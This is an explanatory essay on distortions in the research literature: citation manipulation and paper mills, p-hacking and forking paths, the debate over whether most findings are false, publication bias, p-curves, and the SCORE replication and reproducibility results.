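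Journals send databases a machine-readable list of each article's references, and someone can add entries to that list that don't appear in the article. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023) describes a study that found such "sneaked" references. One researcher had gained 1,564 citations from them, and three journals had gained 826, 537 and 428. Authors usually have no access to the list, so the manipulation points to someone on the publishing side. It is unusually easy to prove, because anyone can compare the list with the printed bibliography.

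### Cancer papers with many citations and few readers

The citations that Ibrahim and colleagues found came mostly from obscure outlets, but a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 found signs of manipulation in prominent cancer journals. The study came from the group whose language model had screened the cancer literature for paper-mill products. According to Rediff, an Indian news site, the group applied the same model to 33,159 articles published in 20 journals between 2012 and 2023, and it flagged 4,085. The flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication but had fewer readers. They mostly cited, and were cited by, other flagged papers.

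Adrian Barnett, a statistician in the group, thinks that customers who buy a paper from a mill get "citations to that paper as part of the bargain", as he told *Nature* in a news story that SoylentNews reposted. These citations would cost the mill almost nothing, since its next paper needs a bibliography anyway.

The journals benefit too. The citation gap between flagged and other papers was widest in the first few years after publication and then shrank, so many of the extra citations arrived while they still counted toward the impact factor. Flagged papers supplied 57% of the citations to *Molecular Cancer* and to the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. According to the Chinese news report *Fake Papers from Paper Mills Are Cited Twice as Often as Real Ones* (Xu, 2026), the group estimated that mill papers might have inflated the second journal's two-year citation rate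 by 10% to 21% a year. The publisher of both journals said it was reviewing the findings. The findings don't show that either journal took part, since a journal's impact factor can rise without its editors knowing why.

How much to trust these findings depends on the model's mistakes. Adam Day, who founded the research-data company Clear Skies, warned that the model is known to flag genuine papers. Barnett agreed that the 4,085 probably include some, but argued that the sample is large enough for the overall pattern to hold. His answer is incomplete because a large sample reduces random error but not errors the model makes consistently.

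If the mistakes in flagging are random, mill papers have a larger citation excess than the flagged group as a whole. With the sensitivity and the lower of the two specificities that Scancar and colleagues measured earlier, about 70% of the flagged papers would come from mills. If the other 30% are genuine papers with ordinary citation counts, the mill papers must have about 70% to 140% more citations than normal for the whole group to have 50% to 100% more.

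Systematic mistakes would be more serious, for example if the model tended to flag genuine work on fashionable topics such as microRNAs in cancer. Such papers collect citations quickly and cite one another because they share a subject, which could explain the extra citations and the closed clusters without any paper mill. It doesn't easily explain the shortage of readers, because a fashionable topic should attract those as well. Readers might be using copies that the journals' counters miss, but that would explain the shortage only if it happened much more often with flagged papers than with others. Extra citations combined with fewer readers are therefore better evidence of manipulation than either extra citations or clustering alone. Comparing flagged and unflagged papers on the same molecule in the same journal would help to distinguish manipulation from the effects of a fashionable topic.

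### Signs of manipulation and their false alarms

A sudden jump in citations can have an innocent cause. For example, a virologist who had worked on coronaviruses for years would have seen their citations jump in 2020. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore used jumps only to choose which profiles to examine, and then looked at where the citations came from.

They also proposed a citation concentration index, which is the largest number n such that n papers each cite the scientist at least n times. In a random sample of 900 profiles, the highest value was 25 and very few exceeded 10, while the five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also scored above 40, because other researchers often cite many of their papers together. To avoid accusing them, the team multiplied the index by the share of the scientist's citations that came from those heavy citers. No laureate then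 scored above 2, whereas four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5. In a database of more than 200 million papers, 485 scientists scored at least 5 and 14,441 scored at least 2.

This correction protects famous scientists better than obscure ones. Laureates pass because thousands of outsiders cite them once or twice, so citations from heavy citers are a small share of their total. Few outsiders cite a specialist on a rare parasite. Suppose she has 400 citations, 144 of them from 12 papers by colleagues that each cite her 12 times. Her adjusted score is 12 × 0.36, or 4.3, which puts her among the roughly 1,200 most suspicious scientists in that database, though her colleagues may have had nobody else to cite. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't necessarily mean misconduct.

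Long review articles can cause the same trouble. Wren and Georgescu (2022), in *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers*, measured how unevenly each author's citations from other people were spread across the citing papers. For the 208 authors with the most uneven spread (the top 1%), they recalculated the figure without reviews that had more than 150 references, and again without the papers of whichever colleague had cited the author most. The second check is useful because a colleague who cites an author often may be a friend, a former student or someone trading citations, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone.

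Co-authorship records can help distinguish citation rings from small fields. Specialists in a narrow subject cite one another, but they also tend to collaborate and train one another's students. According to *Beyond genuine collaboration* (2026), researchers associated with paper mills have unusually loose co-authorship networks, in which a person's co-authors have seldom worked with each other. A dense cluster of citations among people who have never collaborated is therefore more suspicious than one among people who have. This check won't catch a ring of real colleagues, because their records look like those of any other small field.

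Reader counts are least reliable for small fields. If a paper has 12 recorded readers and eight citations, two copies shared by email would noticeably change the ratio. The measure works for thousands of cancer papers, but not for judging one author. In *Tackling paper mills*, written for journal editors, Soulière similarly recommends quarterly audits of citation patterns because behaviour that looks trivial in one manuscript may stand out across many.

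Correctly detecting fake citations doesn't reveal who arranged them. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a network of fake articles while checking who had cited her on Google Scholar. Somebody had used a language model to reword real research and posted the results on preprint servers. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, the researchers who gained most from the citations denied any involvement and said they had reported the articles themselves. They may be telling the truth, since anyone can upload a paper that cites a stranger, either to hide who ordered the citations or to discredit a rival. A committee that ranked candidates by citations would favour these researchers whether or not they were involved.

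Correct accusations can harm people, as mistaken ones do. In 2025, a Swiss court convicted a man of defamation after he identified dozens of conference proceedings with signs of citation manipulation. Months later, a computing society withdrew works for "citation falsification", as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) noted. An appeals court has since overturned the conviction.

### How much information citations still carry

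Most citations show no sign of manipulation. In the random sample of 900 profiles, the great majority of authors had never received more than one citation from the same paper. Fabricated references are rarer still, at about one in 24,000 in the audit that CIDRAP reported. These figures make it unlikely that bought citations dominate the record, though they don't measure how well ordinary citations track quality.

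The size of the known distortions helps show which comparisons to trust. Publication in a more prominent journal can double a paper's citations without any difference in quality, as the comparison of identical papers showed. The flagged cancer papers had up to twice as many citations as others in their first years. So if one young paper in molecular oncology has 30 citations and another has 20, the gap is very weak evidence of which is better. A gap of 300 to 20 is more informative, because neither effect alone could produce it. Similarly, inflation of 10% to 21% can reorder neighbouring journals in a ranking but can't turn an impact factor of 5 into one of 30.

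Large gaps between individual scientists need more care, since a scientist can apparently acquire 2,025 citations in a year. The easiest check is to look the person up in Scopus as well, where nearly all of the suspicious citations disappeared. But Scopus also leaves out legitimate work. *Using Google Scholar institutional level data* puts the coverage of Scopus and its main rival at around 50% in the social sciences and 30% in the arts and humanities, compared with up to 90% for Google Scholar. A committee that switches to Scopus will judge a chemist more safely but may overlook most of what a historian has written. Switching also doesn't help with molecular oncology, where the suspicious citations go to papers in well-known journals.

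The source of a citation also matters. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews published between 2013 and 2024 directly cite a retracted paper-mill article. The share citing any paper-mill article must be higher, because journals have retracted fewer than a third of the suspected mill papers. Even so, systematic reviewers have to read and assess the studies they include, so it is harder for an unread paper to get a citation from a systematic review than from another paper in the same special issue.

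## How the search for significant results produces false findings

Gaming the significance threshold puts false findings into the literature, while inflated publication and citation counts mostly mislead people about scientists. A researcher can game the threshold without inventing any data. When a treatment has no effect, a test still gives a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty. That 5% error rate holds only if the researcher chooses one analysis before seeing the data and reports it whatever the result.

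### P-hacking step by step

Suppose a psychologist tests whether a breathing exercise improves mood, and in fact it doesn't. Her first comparison isn't significant, so she tries a second mood questionnaire. She drops participants who answered suspiciously fast, adjusts for age and sex, and recruits ten more people. When one analysis gives a p-value of 0.04, she stops and reports only that one. She could defend each step on its own, but a reader of her paper sees a single test with an apparent 5% error rate.

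The real error rate is higher than 5% because each analysis is another chance to get a false positive. When there is no effect, a test correctly comes out null 95% of the time, so k independent tests all come out null with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. The psychologist's analyses use the same data and so aren't independent, which means the risk grows more slowly than the formula implies.

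Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations in *False-Positive Psychology* to measure the risk of a false positive when analyses overlap. They generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect, starting from 20 people per group, and counted how often at least one analysis in a set was significant.

| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
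| Whether to add 10 people per group after a null result | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

The four choices allow up to 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses of one experiment. These analyses overlap, so together they are about as likely to produce at least one false positive as 18 independent tests. A stricter threshold of 0.01 doesn't solve the problem, because the four choices still give a false positive 21.5% of the time, when the rate should be 1%.

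These figures don't account for researchers' choices about which participants or responses to exclude, which also give them plenty of freedom. Simmons and colleagues found that researchers in about 30 articles from one psychology journal had discarded responses faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, depending on the article. None of these cutoffs is clearly wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives a significant result.

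Stopping data collection once the result is significant produces more false positives, because the p-value moves up and down as data arrive and someone who tests repeatedly can stop at a low point. The practice seems harmless to many researchers, perhaps because more data usually make a result more reliable. In the simulations, a researcher who began with 10 people per group, and tested again every time after adding one person to each group, got a false positive 22% of the time before reaching 50 per group. Testing after every 20 additions per group lowered the rate to 12.7%. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop by looking at their results.

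Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song can make people younger. They reported that among 20 students, those who heard the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date than those who heard an instrumental piece, with a p-value of 0.040. The team had actually tested 34 students with three songs, asked them a dozen questions, and checked the results after every ten or so participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33. Their short report contained no false statement and met the reporting standards of the time.

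### Forking paths without any intent to cheat

Simmons and colleagues blame p-hacking on ambiguous decisions combined with a wish for significant results, and they say they have done it themselves. In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that false positives become more common even without that wish. A researcher who runs only one test, of a hypothesis chosen in advance, can still have a false-positive rate above 5%.

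One of their examples concerns whether the political context of a maths problem affects how well Democrats and Republicans solve it. According to *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, an effect only in men, an effect only in women, or a difference between the two could each have counted as support. A researcher might plot the data, notice a gap among the men, and test it there, when she would have tested the women if the gap had appeared among them. If there is no real effect and the two groups are equally large, always testing the more promising one gives a false positive 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time, nearly double the usual 5%, even though she runs only one test.

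This happens because a p-value depends on the results that other samples would have given, and so also on how the researcher would have analysed them. Gelman (2016) therefore argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that knowing which analyses a researcher ran is not enough. A complete and honest list would contain one test and omit the one the researcher would have run on different data.

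Some choices that depend on the data are much safer than others. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of transforming a variable because it is skewed in the sample. If the researcher checks the skew across all participants, without knowing who received the treatment, the choice can't favour a difference between the groups, and the error rate stays close to 5%. The error rate rises when the choice depends on the comparison the researcher wants to make. The argument about forking paths therefore identifies a risk but not its size in any given paper.

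Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, avoids the word "p-hacking" because it unfairly suggests bad intent and because it lets researchers who don't fish for results assume that their work is fine. The second reason matters more for finding the cause of false results. A researcher on a forking path chooses her analysis after seeing the data, but she isn't gaming in Jonker and Mauw's sense, because she does nothing for the sake of the metric. A professor with a permanent post could do the same, and so could a computer program. Career pressure probably adds to the problem, because a researcher who needs a significant result has a reason to try another path.

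### What share of significant findings are true

The share of significant findings that are true depends on the false-positive rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. A 5% false-positive rate therefore does not mean that 95% of significant findings are true. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20% are true, with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate, they detect 100 of the 200 true effects and get false positives for 40 of the 800 false hypotheses. Of the 140 significant findings, 100 are true, or 71%.

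If p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 30%, roughly the rate for three open choices in the simulations, the false positives increase from 40 to 240. Now only 100 of 340 significant findings are true, or 29%. In general:

share of findings that are true = (true hypotheses × power) / (true hypotheses × power + false hypotheses × false-positive rate)

| Hypotheses that are true | 50% power, 5% false positives | 20% power, 5% false positives | 50% power, 30% false positives |
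|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 80% | 63% |
| 20% | 71% | 50% | 29% |
| 10% | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| 1% | 9% | 4% | 2% |

The figures in the last column are slightly too low, because p-hacking also turns up some true effects that a single test would have missed. If p-hacking makes nonsignificant results significant equally often whether or not the effect is real, the 29% becomes about 34%.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this argument famous. Ioannidis added a bias term, u, for the share of analyses that should have come out null but that researchers report as findings anyway. For a well-run trial with 80% power, an even chance that the treatment works and a u of 10%, he calculated that 85% of significant findings are true. For a large exploratory study of disease risks, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and a u of 30%, the figure was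 20%. He concluded that most findings are false in most fields.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) pointed out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication improves the odds that a finding is true. In the example above, a second significant result from an independent team raises the probability that the finding is true from 71% to 96%. If both teams have a false-positive rate of 30%, the probability rises only from 29% to 41%.

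### Objections to the claim that most findings are false

Nobody knows what share of hypotheses in a field are true, and the answer changes greatly from one row of the table to the next. For this reason, Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, accused Ioannidis of begging the question. The objection means that Ioannidis's argument doesn't prove anything about actual literatures, but it still gives readers reason to distrust surprising findings from small studies with many possible analyses.

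Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response under the same main title, objected to the bias term. Because u stays the same however strong the evidence is, it limits what any study can establish. With a u of 10% and one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, a significant finding cannot have more than a 50% chance of being true, even in an enormous study. They also objected that Ioannidis treated a p-value of 0.001 the same as one of 0.049. In his examples, findings were more likely true than false only in designs where he had assumed the hypothesis had at least an even chance of being true beforehand, which makes the argument partly circular.

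In his reply, Ioannidis (2007) said that even without bias, the share of significant findings that are true would probably stay below 50% for most smaller, non-randomised studies. The share was below 50% in seven of his own nine scenarios. Setting the bias term, u, to zero raises it from 20% to 62% for exploratory studies with high power, and from 41% to 84% for meta-analyses of small, inconclusive studies. The other five scenarios stay below 50%, but all of them assume a power of only 20%, so his claim holds if most studies have power that low. The fixed bias term is most plausible for small studies with flexible analyses, and least plausible for a large trial that declared its main outcome in advance.

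Ioannidis also claimed that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams pursue the same question. Goodman and Greenland answered that more studies produce more false positives in total but not a higher proportion of them. The two sides count different things. If ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses above, 71% of their significant findings are still true. But at least one team will get a significant result for nearly all of the 200 true hypotheses and for 40% of the 800 false ones, so only 38% of the hypotheses with any significant result are true. The lower figure applies to a reader who hears about the one success and none of the nine failures.

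Another criticism is that Ioannidis divided hypotheses into true and false, although real effects come in all sizes. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, repeated his scenarios with effects of varying size and counted a hypothesis as true if the effect exceeded a minimum. The share of true findings for the well-run trial fell from 85% to between 76% and 84%, depending on how they distributed the effects, and the scenarios that had been below 50% stayed below it. They kept his assumptions about power and bias, so their result answers only this criticism.

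Published p-values provide the most direct challenge. If an effect doesn't exist, every p-value is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones should fall in each band of 0.01 between zero and 0.05. Real effects produce mostly very small p-values. In *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, Jager and Leek (2013) analyzed 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of four leading medical journals and one epidemiology journal. They used this difference to estimate that 14% of the significant results were false positives.

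Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) tried to improve on an earlier method, which has trouble telling a nonexistent effect from a real one in a study with low power. In *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, they calculated the largest share of significant results that could be false positives, given the data. They estimated that about 30% of the tests in clinical trials would be significant if journals published every result. The false-positive share is largest if every nonsignificant result comes from testing an effect that doesn't exist, which gives (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.95), or about 12%. Their more exact estimate was 13%, with a margin of error from 8% to 21%.

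That formula uses 0.05 on the assumption that false hypotheses still give significant results only 5% of the time. If p-hacking doubled that rate to 10%, the same calculation would give 26%. Even so, most significant findings from trials in these journals are probably true. The estimate doesn't support the same confidence about small exploratory studies in less selective journals. Ioannidis later used milder wording, writing in *How to Make More Published Research True* (2014) that "many" published findings are "false or exaggerated".

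### Publication bias and hypotheses written after the results

Significant results are more likely than others to be written up and published. This publication bias can mislead readers even if nobody p-hacks. If twenty laboratories each run one honest test of a useless drug, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a significant result. If a journal publishes only that result, readers are in the same position as if one laboratory had run twenty independent analyses and reported only the significant one. Requiring researchers to disclose all their analyses would expose the single laboratory but not the twenty, since each of them ran only one. Simmons and colleagues admit that their proposed disclosure rules can't reveal unpublished studies.

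Publication bias hides the null results that would help readers recognise a false finding, though it doesn't change the 71% in the earlier example, which already counts only significant findings. It also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by 2 points, and studies' estimates of that effect are typically off by 2 points in either direction. An estimate has to reach nearly 4 points to be significant, and about 17% of studies will get there by luck. If only those are published, every published estimate will be about double the true effect or larger.

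Writing the hypothesis after seeing the results is a separate practice, often called HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known". A researcher might notice that a drug seemed to help left-handed patients over 60 and then present this as a prediction. The p-value may be correctly calculated, but readers will assume the hypothesis had perhaps an even chance of being true beforehand, when it was one of a hundred patterns that could have turned up. In effect, they use the first row of the table when they should use the last. Gelman and Loken's forking paths differ because the hypothesis does come first.

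Much of the selection happens before a journal sees the paper. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) cites a study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits of experiments run through a shared survey programme. Null results from these experiments were less likely to be published, largely because researchers were less likely to write them up. In a separate study of confidential journal submissions, p-values were already clustered on the favourable side of the significance threshold at submission, and peer review had little effect on the pattern. Journals may still be partly responsible, because authors may be anticipating what editors want.

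### Detecting the problem in published p-values

A reader can seldom tell from one paper whether its author tried other analyses, but large collections of results can reveal the practice. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) examined 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. P-values above 0.25 were common, those between 0.25 and 0.10 were scarce, and there was a bump just below 0.05. The number of results missing from the scarce range equalled 10% to 20% of the tests that were just significant. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that economists had turned nearly significant results into significant ones by choosing among analyses.

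Journals' preferences alone can't easily explain this pattern. A journal that favours significant results should reject a result with a p-value of 0.40 at least as readily as one with 0.15, yet results near 0.15 were scarcer. The inference is safest for tests of an author's main claims, because authors also run checks in which they hope for a null result, such as whether two groups were alike before a treatment, and these add high p-values for a different reason. *Corrigendum* (Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) corrected some errors in the original reasoning and code, and describes the effects on the conclusions as minor.

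Rounding can create a false cluster. If a paper reports an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 2, just past the 1.96 needed for significance, although the unrounded figures might fall short. Jager and Leek found spikes in medical p-values at 0.01, 0.02 and other round numbers. A cluster also doesn't show which papers are at fault, and results from p-hackers who keep going until the p-value is far below 0.05 won't appear in it.

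A p-curve shows the distribution of the significant p-values, those below 0.05, from a group of studies. If the studied effect doesn't exist and nobody has p-hacked, the curve is flat, with 20% of the values below 0.01. If the effect is real and the studies have 50% power, about 54% of the values fall below 0.01 and only about 7% between 0.04 and 0.05. Researchers who stop at the first significant result tend to get p-values just under 0.05, which raises the curve at that end. Because a p-curve excludes null results, it can be used even when they were never published. Neves and colleagues credit Simonsohn and others with this use of p-values. In their own simulations, literatures with more false findings had higher typical p-values.

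But some kinds of p-hacking look like real evidence on a p-curve. If researchers each run 20 independent tests of nonexistent effects and report only their smallest p-value, about 28% of the significant p-values they report will be below 0.01. Honest studies of a real effect with only 10% power produce about the same share. A reader who has only the significant p-values would struggle to tell a literature made up entirely of false findings from one made up entirely of true ones.

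P-curves have a similar problem when a literature mixes true and false findings. If half of the significant findings are false and half come from real effects studied with 50% power, about 37% of the significant p-values fall below 0.01, so the curve as a whole suggests a real effect. A p-curve also cannot detect confounding. If coffee drinkers smoke more, a large enough study will link coffee to lung cancer with a tiny p-value even if coffee is harmless.

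### How many null results are missing from political science

Another approach is to compare the number of published null results with the number that researchers should be getting. Briggs and colleagues did this for political science, using the language model GPT-5 mini to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010. When tested against answers the team had checked, the model missed fewer features of the articles than trained graduate students did. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, 18% reported at least one null result, and only 1.7% reported null results alone.

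To estimate how many there should be, Briggs and colleagues assumed that 75% of political scientists' hypotheses are true and used earlier research to put average power at 25%. The probability that a test comes out null is then 1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05), or 80%. If a study runs five independent tests, the probability that all five come out null is 0.8^5, or 33%. The observed share is about one-twentieth of that.

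From this gap, they calculate that a study whose five tests are all null has about a 3.8% chance of being published with any null result in its abstract. Their model assumes that researchers report every significant result, so such a study is about 26 times less likely to appear than one that found a significant result. They describe the difference as one to two orders of magnitude, but that range applies to individual test results, for which the penalty is larger than for whole studies.

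The estimate depends heavily on power. At 50% power, only 9% of five-test studies would find nothing, and at 80% power fewer than 1% would, which is below the share that Briggs and colleagues observed. The estimate also assumes that the five tests are independent, which lowers the expected share of studies that find nothing. Tests of a single idea tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, 39% of studies would find nothing even at 80% power. Selection could be weak only if political scientists ran powerful studies whose tests were largely unrelated, which is hard to believe.

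It is less clear how the null results disappear. Researchers may abandon the studies, journals may reject them, or papers may report the results but leave them out of the abstract. P-hacking could also explain the gap, even if every study were published. Under the same assumptions, researchers would have to turn about 45% of their null tests into significant ones, which is high but within the range of bias that Ioannidis considered. Briggs and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to readers because abandoning a study leaves the other findings as reliable as before, while p-hacking adds findings that may be false.

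The pattern hardly varies across the discipline. Null-only abstracts made up 2.3% of the statistical articles in the top three journals and 3.1% of experiments. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* had the highest share of any journal, at 13%. Among preregistered studies, in which researchers recorded their plans before seeing the data, 6.3% had null-only abstracts and 39% mentioned at least one null result in the abstract. Researchers who choose to preregister may already have been more willing to report null results.

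The share of null-only abstracts also barely changed, from 1.8% in 2010–2014 to 1.7% in 2020–2024, even though the share of statistical articles with available data or code rose from around 10% to 50% during the period. Shared data let other people check a published analysis, but they don't reveal studies that researchers never wrote up.

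## How many published findings fail replication, and what that shows about the cause

The formula for the share of true findings depends on numbers that nobody knows, such as how many of a field's hypotheses are true. Replication studies avoid that problem by testing published claims again on new data and counting how many hold up. In the social and behavioural sciences, about half do. Honest researchers who test unlikely hypotheses or run small studies could produce the same rate, so it does not prove that scientists game the significance threshold.

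### Replication, reproduction and robustness

Suppose a study of 2,000 children finds that those who went to nursery later did better at school. Repeating the same analysis on the same children is a reproduction, which should give the same numbers. Analysing the same children in a different but reasonable way, for instance by adjusting for their parents' income, tests the finding's robustness. A replication asks the question again with other children. Nosek and Errington (2020) draw these distinctions in *What is replication?*

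A reproduction can expose coding mistakes and misprinted numbers, but it can't expose p-hacking, because an analysis picked out of twenty gives the same p-value whenever someone repeats it on the same data. A robustness test may catch p-hacking, since other analysts will probably make different choices. But if the original sample was unusual by chance, both checks are likely to confirm the false finding, and only new data can expose it.

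### The first large replication projects

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies, and 39% matched the original results, according to The New York Times (2026). *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* notes that other definitions of success gave rates from 36% to 68%, and that a similar project in economics reported 61% to 78%. Nosek and Errington report that 90 of 190 claims, or 47%, replicated successfully across six projects in the social and behavioural sciences.

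Replications also fail outside research on people's behaviour. Brian Nosek, who also helped to lead the psychology project, joined cancer researchers in repeating 50 laboratory experiments, some on animals and some on human cells. According to The New York Times, most of the results did not hold up. The political climate doesn't affect cells in a dish, so changing social conditions can't be a general explanation for failed replications, although laboratories do differ in their materials and techniques.

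### The SCORE replications

The largest test so far comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. SCORE began in 2019 as an attempt to predict which findings would replicate, and it involved 865 researchers. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published the replications in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

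The team started with a random sample of 3,900 papers from 62 well-known journals, published between 2009 and 2018, treated 1,500 of them as candidates for replication, and looked for researchers with the expertise and money to replicate them. These researchers completed replications of 274 claims, all of them positive results, from 164 papers in 54 journals. They used the original materials where they could, and independent reviewers checked each plan in advance, together with an original author if one agreed. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one.

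Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also calculated the rate with each paper weighted equally and its weight divided among its claims. That rate was 49.3%, with a confidence interval of 43.8% to 54.7%.

The effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The square of the correlation, which is the share of variation in one thing that goes along with variation in another, fell from about 6% to 1%. The effect was smaller in the replication than in the original for 80% of papers. If the published estimates had been unbiased, this should have been true of about half.

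| Discipline | Papers replicated | Success rate | Median original correlation | Median replication correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The differences in success rates between disciplines could easily be due to chance. Education had the highest rate, but with only 13 papers its margin of error is about plus or minus 26 percentage points. The 164 papers are also not a random sample of the 3,900, because teams tended to take on studies they could afford to repeat. Psychology made up 24% of the original pool but 35% of the completed replications. A ten-year study of school leavers is much harder to repeat than an online experiment, and nobody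 knows whether such expensive studies replicate more or less often.

### How the success rate depends on the criterion

Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen criteria for a successful replication, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The extreme figures come from criteria with known faults, so the range probably overstates how much the replication rate depends on the choice of criterion.

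The 74.8% comes from pooling the original study with the replication and testing whether the combined result is significant. Since the team chose only significant originals, the pooled result is biased toward significance. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) calculated how this test performs on studies of the sizes found in SCORE. When no effect exists, the pooled result can still be significant up to 73% of the time if the replication is small.

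The 28.6% figure is based on whether the original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the new data well. A large replication has a narrow interval, and published estimates tend to be too high, so real effects often fail this test. Van Aert and colleagues advise against using it.

The 49.3% comes from counting a replication as successful only if it found a significant result in the same direction as the original. A nonexistent effect would pass this test only about 2.5% of the time, but the test counts every inconclusive replication as a failure. Another of the thirteen criteria fails a finding only if the replication shows that the effect was too small for the original study to have had even a one-in-three chance of detecting it. About 69% of papers passed. So new data confirmed roughly half of the papers, contradicted about three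 in ten, and left around a fifth unresolved.

### Why a failed replication need not mean a false finding

The 99.6% power figure applies to effects as large as the published ones, and most real effects are probably smaller. A replication with the median sample of 545 participants has about a 65% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. About a third of replications of real effects that size would therefore fail, even if the replicators did everything right.

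Published effects are too large partly because journals favour significant results, as in the tutoring example earlier. The effect tends to look smaller when someone measures it again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the true correlation is 0.10 and each study has 206 people, the median sample size in the original papers, the significant estimates average 0.18. Perfect replications would average 0.10, which is 44% smaller, even if nobody had p-hacked. The fall in SCORE was larger, from 0.25 to 0.10. This example is too simple to explain a fall across many different studies, but it shows that selection alone could account for a good part of it.

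Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, which added slightly to this selection. Most of it had already happened before publication, since 89.6% of the 3,066 claims in a subsample of 200 papers were statistically significant.

The world may also have changed between the two studies. Tyner and colleagues give the example of an American study from 2009 that showed participants something about President Obama. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original effect was about Obama, about presidents or about leaders in general, which may not be clear from the original paper.

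Some replications suggest that such differences matter. In 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If every original finding had been false, chance would have produced this only 2.5% of the time, so most of these reversals must have another cause, such as a real difference between the populations or a fault in one of the studies.

Van Aert and colleagues tried to estimate the true effects by combining each original with its replication and correcting for the fact that the original was significant. They compared four possible effect sizes, and the average weight of evidence was 28% for no effect, 32% for a small one, 26% for a medium one and 15% for a large one. For 23% of the pairs, none of the four sizes was clearly the best fit. The method doesn't correct for p-hacking, which would make the original evidence look stronger than it is, so the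 share of false findings is probably higher than 28%. It can't be much above 52% in this sample, because nearly all false findings fail to replicate and only about half of the papers failed.

A successful replication can also mislead. If richer parents are more likely to send their children to nursery, a second study, of different children, may find the same difference in school results between those who attended and those who didn't, even if nursery had no effect.

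### What happens when others analyse the original data

SCORE also tested reproducibility and robustness. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) examined 600 papers, only 144 of which (24%) had data available. They rebuilt the data for some others from public sources. Of the 143 papers they could assess, 53.6% reproduced exactly and 73.5% at least approximately.

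The standard for "approximately" is fairly generous. It allows effects to differ by up to 15% and p-values by up to 0.05, so a published p-value of 0.04 could become 0.08 and still pass. But many of the failures probably reflect missing information rather than wrong results. The Center for Open Science (2026), the nonprofit that coordinated the replications, reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* that 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when the authors had shared both data and code. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, only 38% did. Miske and colleagues point out that such a failure may be due to the person doing the reproduction.

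Only 105 of the 600 papers, or 17.5%, reproduced at least approximately, counting papers without usable data as unverified. The 17.5% is the share of this literature that an outsider could confirm, while the 73.5% is a better guide to how accurately authors report their analyses.

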